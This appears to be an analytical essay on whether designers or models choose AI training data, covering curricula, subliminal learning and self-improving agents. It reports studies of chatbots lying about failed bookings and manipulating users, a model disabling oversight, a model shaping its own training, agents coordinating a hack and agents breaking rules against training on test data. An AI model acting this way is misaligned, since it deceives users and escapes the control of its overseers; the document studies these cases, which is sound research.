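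The model does not know which goals are possible. A second copy of it learns to predict the chance of success at each goal, and a program compares the current prediction with an older one:

estimated progress = |*C*(now) − *C*(earlier)|

If the predicted chance of growing a particular plant has risen from 20% to 50%, the estimated progress on that goal is 0.3. The program picks some goals at random, and this share falls from 100% to 20% during training. It picks the rest in proportion to their estimated progress. As a result, it soon spends little time on goals that the model always fails or has mastered.

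After 500,000 attempts, the model succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method in the comparison did this without experts to group the goals. When experts did group them, an older method learned faster, because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that it could easily ignore.

More of the selection depends on learning here than in the other examples. The designers wrote the list of goals, but they did not write the predictions or specify which goals are similar enough that progress on one suggests progress on another. In a further test, Gaven and colleagues replaced every goal with a new one partway through training, and the system continued with the new goals.

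Robots can work in the same way. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes a humanoid robot that was given no particular target and chose goals based on learning progress. It discovered increasingly complex skills, including using one tool to work another. The goals came from several spaces with hundreds of dimensions each, so nobody could have listed them all, but a designer can still choose the dimensions.

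In self-play, the current model is its own opponent, so no one has to supply a list of tasks. The practice games depend only on the selection rule that humans wrote, the model's current weights and any random numbers. When an update makes the model better at attacking, it also faces a better attacker in the next game.

This can keep the opponent at a useful level, but it doesn't guarantee useful practice. Markovitch and Scott note that Arthur Samuel's draughts program got worse after playing a poor opponent. A model that plays itself could have a similar problem if both sides overlook the same good reply, since neither would punish moves that allow it. Riddle says the learner may choose between trying new positions and practising variations on promising lines. Designers can make even that choice themselves by setting how often the program tries a random move.

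### How far the designers' knowledge reaches

Designers have the strongest claim to these selections when they can say in advance what kind of item the rule will pick, including any it favours by mistake. Before their program had picked anything, Chen and colleagues proved that their score peaks at a 50% success rate. Graves and colleagues proved that prediction gain favours tasks with noisy results, and proposed measuring the gain on a fresh example from the same task instead.

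Gordon and desJardins describe learning as a search on several levels. The system searches for a hypothesis, for a bias that guides that search, and sometimes for a way of choosing the bias. The two then ask why anyone should separate the levels, since "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias". By the same reasoning, a fixed timetable and an adaptive curriculum are both programs that people wrote.

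Their practical answer is that separate levels make a system easier to design and let engineers tell which level caused a problem. That doesn't show that the levels matter for attribution. A better reason to separate them here is that people usually approve a system at only one level. A team that approves the rule "prefer problems the model solves half the time" has not approved a month of training on geometry, even if the rule ends up selecting geometry.

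The rule also doesn't determine what the model will find difficult. Two models can apply the same rule to the same problems and get different lessons, as Qwen's two sizes did. Each lesson then changes the scores that decide the next one. For example, if the support assistant trains on 60 conversations about kettles on Monday, it may be more confident about kettles on Tuesday, and up to 60 of the hundred places then go to other subjects. A question about refunds can be selected because the model has improved at something else, even if its confidence about refunds hasn't changed.

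Some of this feedback corrects itself. In prioritised replay, the program practises more on experiences with large errors, which usually reduces those errors, and then it moves on to others. The designers may not know what order it will follow, but they have good reason to expect the largest errors to shrink.

Other feedback prolongs the effects of accidental early results. Schaul and colleagues found this problem in a simpler version of their rule, which always replayed the move with the largest recorded error. The program updates a move's recorded error only when it replays that move. A move with a small recorded error at first might therefore keep its low priority for a very long time, even after changes in the weights had made it worth replaying. They added randomness partly to give every move a chance of being replayed.

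Repeating the training is one way to separate the designers' part from the rest. Graves and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights and found that training consistently started with short strings and moved to long ones later. They hadn't specified that order, but a designer who has seen it emerge and reruns the program to get it has chosen it, in the same sense that the legislature that taxed the only lighthouse owner chose who would pay. The designer has not chosen details that vary between runs.

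The system does not necessarily choose the particular items either. It is more reasonable to say that it does when the program uses prediction gain or estimated progress, because such a program would change its picks if practice stopped helping. The "least sure" rule would not, and neither would prioritised replay, which can keep returning to an error that no amount of practice will remove. Under rules like these, no one chooses the particular item, though the designers chose what kind it would be.

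## Choices that no one wrote into a rule

A model can affect what it learns even when no rule picks examples for it. Sometimes the effect is only a by-product, but a model might also tamper with its own training to get a particular result. Only tampering looks like a choice, though many real cases fall somewhere between the two.

### Answers that become training data

Suppose the retailer trains its support assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant answers customers, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant's own answers are its training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this on-policy learning, because the system improves the same policy it uses to act. In off-policy learning, the data can come from a different policy, such as a human demonstrator's. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*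 (2026), several widely used methods for training language models are on-policy.

On-policy training can build only on what the model already does. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes it as local improvement, since rewards change behaviour only in situations that the model actually reaches. For example, suppose the assistant can either answer at once or ask the customer a question first, and it asks with probability *p*. In the simplest form of training, the average push towards asking is proportional to

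*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₁ is the average score when it asks and *r*₀ the average score when it doesn't. If asking scores better, the push is about 25 times as strong at *p* = 0.5 as at *p* = 0.01. If the assistant never asks, there is no push at all, however useful its questions would have been.

The assistant's habits therefore determine much of what it learns, as a model's habits also do when it plays against itself. The designers chose to train the assistant on its own answers, but the assistant's influence on its data is not yet a choice, because nothing in the assistant has to represent that influence. Training makes an answer more likely because of its score, not because of the examples that answer will later bring in. A program that used a single stored number to decide whether to ask or answer would influence its data in the same way.

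### Learners that make their data easier

Some training procedures reward a system for changing its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm's effect on the distribution of its own inputs. Its main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

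Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to see which learners would exploit such an opportunity. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that are zero on average, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever the program's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zeros gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Always predicting zero for the first number and slightly more than 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the second number's penalty but removes the first number's penalty of 1, so the total falls to about 1.25.

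In the other test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The experimenters set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect.

Programs with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues used population-based training to tune the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. This method trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. But a copy that had made its own data easier tended to score better at the next comparison, so the method spread that copy's weights. With large populations, the programs often failed both tests.

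The objective was the same with and without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means. The adaptation test similarly suggests that the training process as a whole pursued the easier data, rather than any single copy. If high second predictions stopped steadying the first number, the population procedure would stop favouring them, but a single copy would not adapt because its own training doesn't take later rounds into account.

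Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people a story increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service more when the top story interests them more. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

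The remedy tested, context swapping, rotates learners among parallel copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its data easier leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. This mostly solved the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender.

Another proposed remedy is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues found that the recommender could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way, because developers usually build the user model from records of how people behaved. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the user model, and then the recommender's policy.

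Later experiments found similar behaviour in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this and to treat the others normally, even when the first group made up only 2% of users.

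These ratings were also the chatbot's next training data, so the chatbot was influencing what it would learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the more general problem of systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

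### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also influence training without being rewarded for it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. In their experiment, as described in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then used the rest to train a "student" that had started as the same model. The training made the student choose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Teachers that behaved badly in many situations passed this on too, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

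Gisler and colleagues tested whether one model could pass a trait to another through ordinary sentences. Their teacher models paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and two other models checked that the meaning had not changed. Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles but less than 4 for owls, wolves and elephants. Even when the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised its students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

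The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and instructed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent directions it can change the model in. They found that the trait passed best at middling ranks and not at all when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in 12.9% without them.

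Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak at intermediate ranks to the choice of learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, students with the smallest add-ons picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Adding more sequences also strengthened the effect. Engineers usually choose the rank and the amount of data based on cost or accuracy, so they could determine whether a student picks up a trait without knowing the trait exists.

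The trait can also last through repeated rounds of training, though it weakens. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the first model generated, and repeated the step until they had ten generations of students. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These figures come from three such chains of models, and Vo and colleagues picked two of the three starting teachers because most of their output passed the filter.

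#### Did anyone select the owl?

The experimenters chose the teacher model's preference for owls, and they trained the student model to see whether it would pick up that preference. In ordinary development, a preference might pass between models without anyone choosing it. A developer could train a new model on an older one's output to improve the new model's arithmetic, and also pass on a preference that nobody had noticed.

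The teacher did not choose the trait for the student either. It would have produced the same numbers if the researchers had thrown them away, so its output did not depend on what the student would learn. The filter selected for correctly formatted numbers, and training selected for weights that predicted those numbers well. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* a liking for owls but not selection *for* it, as with the green balls in the sorting toy.

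*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that giving the teacher model one preference could change the student model's others too, with related traits changing together. An experimenter who chose one colour for the teacher therefore did not choose everything that changed in the student.

Feng and colleagues describe a related method, logit-linear selection, which starts with existing pairs of answers, one in each pair marked as better. For each pair, a program calculates how much an instruction such as "You love owls" would increase a model's preference for the better answer. It then trains the student only on the pairs with the highest scores. As in subliminal learning, a reader might find nothing about owls in the data. But someone wrote the selection rule in order to pass on the preference, so that person chose it, even without reading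 any of the pairs.

### Interference that nobody asked for

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues' *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) mentions a report of a model that, without being asked, answered strategically to shape the effects of its training. Agents have overstepped in other ways. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident from that summer in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

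### When to call a choice emergent

Three criteria help to separate an emergent choice from a mere influence on training:

- no written rule calls for the choice;
- the choice varies with its expected effect on what the system will learn;
- the choice persists when the designers change the rule.

"Written rule" has to include prompts and instructions as well as code. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then saw it disable an oversight mechanism. The instruction did not mention oversight, but it permitted almost anything. It is easier to judge whether a choice was written into a rule when the rule is specific.

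The second criterion applies the adaptation test to learning. Suppose the support assistant starts copying conversations about kettles into its training folder. If it stops once it finds out that the folder is no longer used for training, the copying depended on its effect on learning. The chatbot that lied about bookings probably fails this criterion, even though its lies influenced its training. It had learned to get good ratings, so it would presumably keep lying if users still rated it but nobody used the ratings for training.

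If a behaviour persists when the training procedure changes, it is not just a quirk of one procedure. A pupil who wants to read about ships will look for ship books under any reading rule the teacher sets. Similarly, if the retailer blocked access to the folder and the assistant found another way to get kettle conversations into its training, the folder's settings would probably not be the cause. But this reasoning only works if the new rule does not reward the same behaviour as the old one. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the chatbot's training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations, which sometimes led to subtler manipulation. User ratings still drove the training, so the behaviour may have persisted only because it was still rewarded.

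No criterion is enough by itself. For example, the preference for owls survived ten rounds of training, but it was not aimed at anything. The table applies all three criteria to the cases so far and to the hypothetical folder case.

| Case | No written rule calls for it? | Varies with its effect on learning? | Persists when the rule changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly "least sure" selection | No, the rule calls for it | No | No |
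| Answers used in on-policy training | No, designers decided to train on them | No | No |
| Shifted data under population-based training | Yes | Yes, for the training process as a whole | Probably not, since ordinary training rarely produces it |
| The chatbot's lies about bookings | Yes | Probably not, only with its effect on ratings | Partly, but the incentive remained |
| A liking for owls passed through numbers | Yes, outside an experiment | No | Sometimes |
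| The assistant copying files into its training folder | Yes | Yes, if it stops when the folder has no effect | Yes, if it finds another route |

Only the invented case clearly meets all three conditions. Unrequested interference by agents is the most plausible real candidate, but deciding whether any particular case qualifies would take experiments as well as a record of what the agents did.

### Is it only a consequence of the objective?

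Someone who agrees with Arthur Samuel could object that even the assistant's copying would be an unforeseen consequence of what its designers told it to maximise. Chan and colleagues quote a version of this view, that the people who design a computer system control what it does. They reply that this view overlooks how machine learning systems respond and interact, and that not all of the resulting surprises are bugs.

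The objective alone does not explain such behaviour. Krueger and colleagues got different behaviour from the same objective by adding a procedure for tuning the learning rate. Feng and colleagues trained student models to predict the same numbers, and the models developed a strong liking for cats or almost none, depending on the size of the add-on. The objection could be widened to cover everything the designers did, including these settings. The behaviour did follow from their decisions and the data, but designers can cause an outcome without choosing it.

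Both descriptions can be true, as they can be of an employee's actions. Suppose a shop pays its staff a bonus for each new loyalty card, and a clerk invents customers to earn more. The fraud is both an unforeseen consequence of the bonus and the clerk's choice, and the employer may still be responsible for it. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that people can be responsible for the systems that act for them, just as employers can be liable for negligent hiring.

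The objection is stronger when designers could have foreseen the behaviour. Since 2020, they have been able to read that adding population-based training to a recommender may change what users want, so calling that change emergent would be a poor excuse.

### Reading purpose into statistics

The opposite mistake is to see a choice where there is only a pattern. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky would learn to sign in sentences. When Terrace studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", which had sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. The earlier researchers had not seriously considered a duller explanation, that apes sign more or less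 at random until they get a treat.

Human-like language makes this mistake easier. *Position* (2026) notes that studies of deception or self-preservation in AI sometimes use terms that imply intent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people may see intentions in a computer because of how they tend to interpret things rather than what the computer can do.

In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, one learner appeared to plan ahead when it was only averaging past rewards. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move, and was set to consider only the current reward. In three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma test, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, as if it were giving up reward now to gain more in the next round. A program that rarely changes its move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and mostly cooperates after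 cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates therefore credit cooperation with a benefit that came from the previous move. Context swapping reduces this behaviour too, so a drop in cooperation after swapping would not prove that a learner had been planning ahead.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of deception between AI agents, defends describing agents in human-like terms because the terms help with prediction. An observer who works out an agent's goal from the first half of its actions can forecast the second half far better. This is a good reason to use the terms, but it does not settle whether the agent made a choice, because an observer can also predict what a sieve will do by supposing that it wants to keep the large balls.

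The model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence too. *Trilemma* uses agents' written reasoning to assess their intentions, but reports that this reasoning fluctuates so much that it is often hard to tell whether an agent acted intentionally. Williams and colleagues found that their training distorted the chatbot's reasoning into justifications for whatever had earned high ratings.

An experiment with a comparison group would be better evidence. If the support assistant copied conversations into its training folder, it might just be saving useful-looking files wherever it can, as people do in the text it learned from. The retailer could run 100 trials, with the folder feeding into training in half of them and only into a backup in the rest, and let the assistant find out which. If it copied files in 40 of the 50 training trials and 38 of the 50 backup trials, a habit of saving files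 would be enough to explain the copying. If it copied files in 40 training trials but only 3 backup trials, the retailer would have good reason to think the assistant was choosing what to learn.

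## Models that write their own training material

In a mixed case, such as a support assistant that practises on customers it has invented, "Who chose the training data?" is too blunt a question, because several different choices lie behind each update. An allocation profile takes them one at a time. It consists of the answers, for one system, to five questions:

- Who sets the objective?
- Who supplies the candidates, which are the examples, tasks or changes that might go into an update?
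- Who scores the candidates?
- Who decides when to update?
- Who can refuse an update?

In the retailer's original nightly job, the designers set the objective and the schedule, and customers supply the conversations. A human-written program scores the conversations using the model's confidence. The retailer can refuse updates only by switching the whole job off. If the assistant invented its own customers, it would supply the conversations itself, but the objective, the schedule, the scoring and the way to refuse updates could stay the same.

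### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning, meaning further training after the main training. The paper calls each piece a "self-edit". In one experiment, the model reads a passage and follows an instruction to list several of its implications. If a passage stated that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed four years later, the self-edit might include the sentence "The bridge closed in 1936."

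Training uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on a self-edit. In the outer loop, the program tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, compares the results of several self-edits, and trains the original model to write self-edits more like the best one. The passages, questions and correct answers come from an existing dataset.

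The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights, initially answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own implications, before any training in the outer loop, raised it to 39.7%. Using implications from GPT-4.1, a much larger model made by OpenAI, instead gave 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, Qwen's own implications gave 47.0%. When the model had to learn from 200 passages at once, Qwen's implications gave 43.8%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4.1's.

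The model wrote its own training data both when it scored 39.7% and when it scored 47.0%, but only the second case looks much like choosing that data. Before the outer loop, nothing linked what the model wrote to what a model would learn from it. The outer loop creates that link by reinforcing self-edits according to the effect of training on them. The retailer's nightly job has no such link. By Dretske's conditions, and arguably by Butlin's stricter one, the trained model has its own reason for writing as it does, although Zweiger and colleagues chose the purpose of the writing.

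In a second experiment, the model had much less freedom. It prepared for visual puzzles by choosing from a menu of tools that could rotate or flip the example grids, set the learning rate, or change the number of passes through the data. Zweiger and colleagues tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Before the outer loop, 8 of the 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, and afterwards 29 did. A configuration worked out by people solved all eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because they could be solved this way.

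*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code. Both projects, however, limit the model to producing data and training settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

The self-edits had some unintended effects. As the model worked through one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, because the reward took no account of them. SEAL also needs ready-made questions for every passage, and Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too. That would change the third answer in the profile, and the model might then raise its reward by writing easier questions.

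### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both invents programming exercises and solves them. A code executor, a program that runs other programs, checks the exercises and the answers.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 7, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues chose these three types of exercise and wrote filters that reject a program if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

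The model tries to solve each exercise several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for having proposed the exercise is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise

If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if seven succeed, it is 0.125. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the exercise.

The number of attempts affects how hard the exercises should be. If the model has a probability *p* of solving an exercise and makes *n* attempts, the average reward for proposing it is

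(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The second term removes the reward when every attempt fails. The average reward is highest when the model solves the exercise about 26% of the time with eight attempts, or about 17% of the time with 16. So when designers choose the number of attempts, *n*, before seeing any exercises, they also set the difficulty that the proposer learns to aim for.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but like the score in the "self-evolving" curriculum, it measures difficulty rather than learning. A program that thoroughly scrambled its input and returned 0 or 1 would pass the filters and continue to receive a reward of about 0.5 on average, even if the model could only guess the output. The model's proposals count as decisions under the adaptation test because they would change if the solver's success rates changed, but their goal is a certain level of difficulty.

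Zhao and colleagues trained a coding version of Qwen2.5 on exercises it wrote itself, and its average over nine tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. The method is called Absolute Zero because it uses no such collected problems. People still contributed the reward formula and the filters, and the model had already completed its main training.

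### An agent that rewrites its own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. Its system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it use tools. The language model never changes, so the system updates only the code around it.

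In each round, a human-written program picks a "parent" from an archive of earlier versions of the agent. A language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests one improvement, and the parent edits its own code to implement the suggestion. The new version takes a coding test with 10 tasks at first and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agent cannot change the archive rules or the way the program picks parents.

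After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent could solve 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agent had given itself a more precise editing tool and had begun to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off.

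Making the edits and selecting which ones to keep are separate choices here. No person wrote the new editing tool or specifically asked for it, but people wrote the tests and the procedure that selects which versions later ones are built from.

#### Successors that can change more of the loop

Later systems give the agent more of these decisions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working and so also influences when updates happen.

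In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt used to request the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by letting the agent rewrite the prompt too. The agent's starting instruction was simply to modify any part of its code.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The agent's accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%. It started at zero because its first answers were in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Agents also built a log of their past scores, a memory of what had worked, and a check for lopsided predictions. One agent had predicted acceptance for 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the check revealed this, a correction raised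 its accuracy to 63%.

The researchers still fixed the tests, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. That rule gives each version a weight of

*w* = *σ* / (1 + *c*)

where *c* is the number of its working children and *σ* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its test score. Suppose one version has a score equal to the average of the top three, so that *σ* = 0.5, and already has four children. Its weight is 0.1. A version that scores ten percentage points lower but has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the program is nearly three times as likely to pick it. The designers wrote this preference for neglected versions into the rule on purpose.

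In a smaller experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for picking parents. It started with random picks, and in every run it soon developed a version of a well-known method that gives a bonus to options tried less often. The average score across two tasks was 0.43 with random picks, 0.49 with the system's own rules and 0.53 with the human-written rule, though these differences could be due to chance. People decided to let the system change the selection rule, and the system wrote the rule that then picked the parents.

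### Agents that do the research

AI companies also give agents the broader job of improving a model, which includes choosing the data and the method. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Companies have already delegated much of the engineering to AI systems. According to *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these systems write most of the code at the companies that build them.

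The evidence on research taste is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Fist and colleagues cite an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. They also cite a METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

The simplest form of delegated research is a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, an agent edits a training script, tests the result, and keeps or discards the change.

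In a much larger version, Zhou and colleagues gave four agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions. The agents received a one-sentence goal, which was to raise the model's score on a set of six tests as high as possible, with no method specified.

The score rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. On a second set of tests, kept secret from the agents, the two models scored 48.2 and 47.9. The campaign cost about $11,800.

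The agents chose the datasets and their proportions, the training methods and the order of the stages. For example, one agent noticed that its model got stuck repeating itself during tests, where it usually had to give its single most likely continuation. In training, the model sampled more freely and rarely got stuck. The agent changed the training so that the model produced a quarter of its practice answers using the test's method. After this change and a new selection of problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

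Zhou and colleagues divide the decisions much as an allocation profile does. The agents make every research decision, a software environment runs and measures the experiments, and an operator sets the goal and decides how long the campaign lasts. Earlier versions of the system required approval for each experiment. They removed that step because such controls held stronger agents back more than they helped, so a rule requiring human approval of updates would have the same drawback.

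The word "self" fits this case less well than it fits the others, because Opus 5.5 chose the data but only Qwen learned from it. Anyone writing a profile for this kind of research has to specify which system they mean.

### The five profiles compared

The table lists the main version of each system. None of these loops pauses for a person to approve individual updates, though people can always end the run.

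| System | Who sets the objective? | Who supplies the candidates? | Who scores them? | Who decides when to update? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Designers | Customers | Designers' program, using the model's confidence | Designers, through a nightly schedule | The retailer, by switching the job off |
| SEAL | Designers | The model, from passages in a dataset | Designers' program, using questions from the dataset | Designers' loop | Designers' program, which reinforces only helpful self-edits |
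| Absolute Zero | Designers | The model | Code executor, using the model's own success rate | Designers' loop | Designers' filters, for invalid exercises |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Designers | The agent, as changes to its code | Coding tests that people wrote | Designers' loop | Designers' program, for versions that can no longer edit code |
| Athanor | Operator | The agents, from public data and their models' output | Fixed tests, whose results the agents interpret | The agents | The operator, by ending the campaign |

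### Shares or levels

Turning a profile into a single figure, such as one fifth for a model that supplies the candidates, would hide the most important information, which is what the model decides. Suppose the retailer is considering two changes to its assistant. In one, the assistant invents its own practice customers, but the designers still define a good answer. In the other, it practises on real conversations but decides for itself what a good answer is. Each change affects one entry out of five, so both assistants would score one fifth. But the first might waste its time on silly questions, while the second might decide that a good answer is one that ends the conversation quickly, and get better every night at getting rid of customers.

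It is better to attribute the choices at each level separately than to divide them by percentage. In Absolute Zero, the designers chose the training loop, including the types of exercise and the reward, and the model chose the exercises. These claims are compatible, just as a publisher can choose the subject of a soup cookbook while the cook chooses which soups to include.

The levels affect each other. SEAL's self-edits became more detailed during training because detailed ones earned more reward, so the designers' objective influenced what the model wrote. As with the curricula, a designer who reruns the training to get detailed self-edits has chosen how detailed they are, but not specific content such as the sentence about the bridge.

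Models at the same level can have different amounts of control over their training material. SEAL could write any sentence about a passage, but for the puzzles it could only combine tools from a preset list. It therefore had more control in the passage experiment, even though "the model" is the answer to the same question in both. Chan and colleagues' idea of underspecification applies here, since the model's control depends on how much people have left open.

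Sometimes no one chooses what a system learns at a given level. Before the outer loop, SEAL's model produced its own training data without choosing what to learn from it, much as customers produce a retailer's training data by shopping.

### "Improve yourself"

Someone who thinks designers make every choice could answer that the instruction only has to be broad enough. If designers tell a system to improve itself in any way it can, they have asked for every improvement it makes. They want improvements and may be confident of getting them, and in the case of the lighthouse tax, wanting an outcome and being confident of it was enough to count as choosing it.

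But the designers chose only the general goal of improvement, not the particular changes. An instruction determines which of two options the system takes only if it rules out the other. "Modify any part of the code" allows the system to add a memory, delete a comment or rename a file, so it can't explain why the system added a memory instead of doing one of the others. "Raise the score as high as possible" does rule out changes that lower the score, so the designers who wrote it can take credit for the system's search for changes that raise it. Where many changes would raise the score, something other than the instruction has to determine which one the system makes. The broader the instruction, the more is left for something else to determine.

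Giving different agents the same instruction shows where some of those decisions come from. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small model, a target test and ten hours on one processor, and let them choose their own data and methods. All the agents relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers, but their methods differed. GPT-5.3 Codex trained a small add-on in nearly every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro retrained all the weights in about two-thirds of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a stage of reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks, and no other company's agents did this. The instruction can't explain these differences, because it was the same for every agent.

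The objector could say that the operator chose the agent's habits by choosing the agent, which is fair if the operator knew about them. All four of Athanor's agents built their first training mixture around the same public dataset, which supplied 76–87% of the examples they took from public sources. Zhou and colleagues had not named or recommended a dataset. Anthropic's staff trained the model that preferred this one, but presumably without Qwen in mind.

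The objection is hardest to defend when agents break the rules. Rank and colleagues told their agents to maximise a test score but forbade them to train on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged most often for breaking this rule, 12 times in 84 runs. Another agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway, possibly because the restriction was no longer in the text available to it. If the researchers chose everything the agents did by giving them a broad instruction to maximise the score, then they chose actions they had forbidden.

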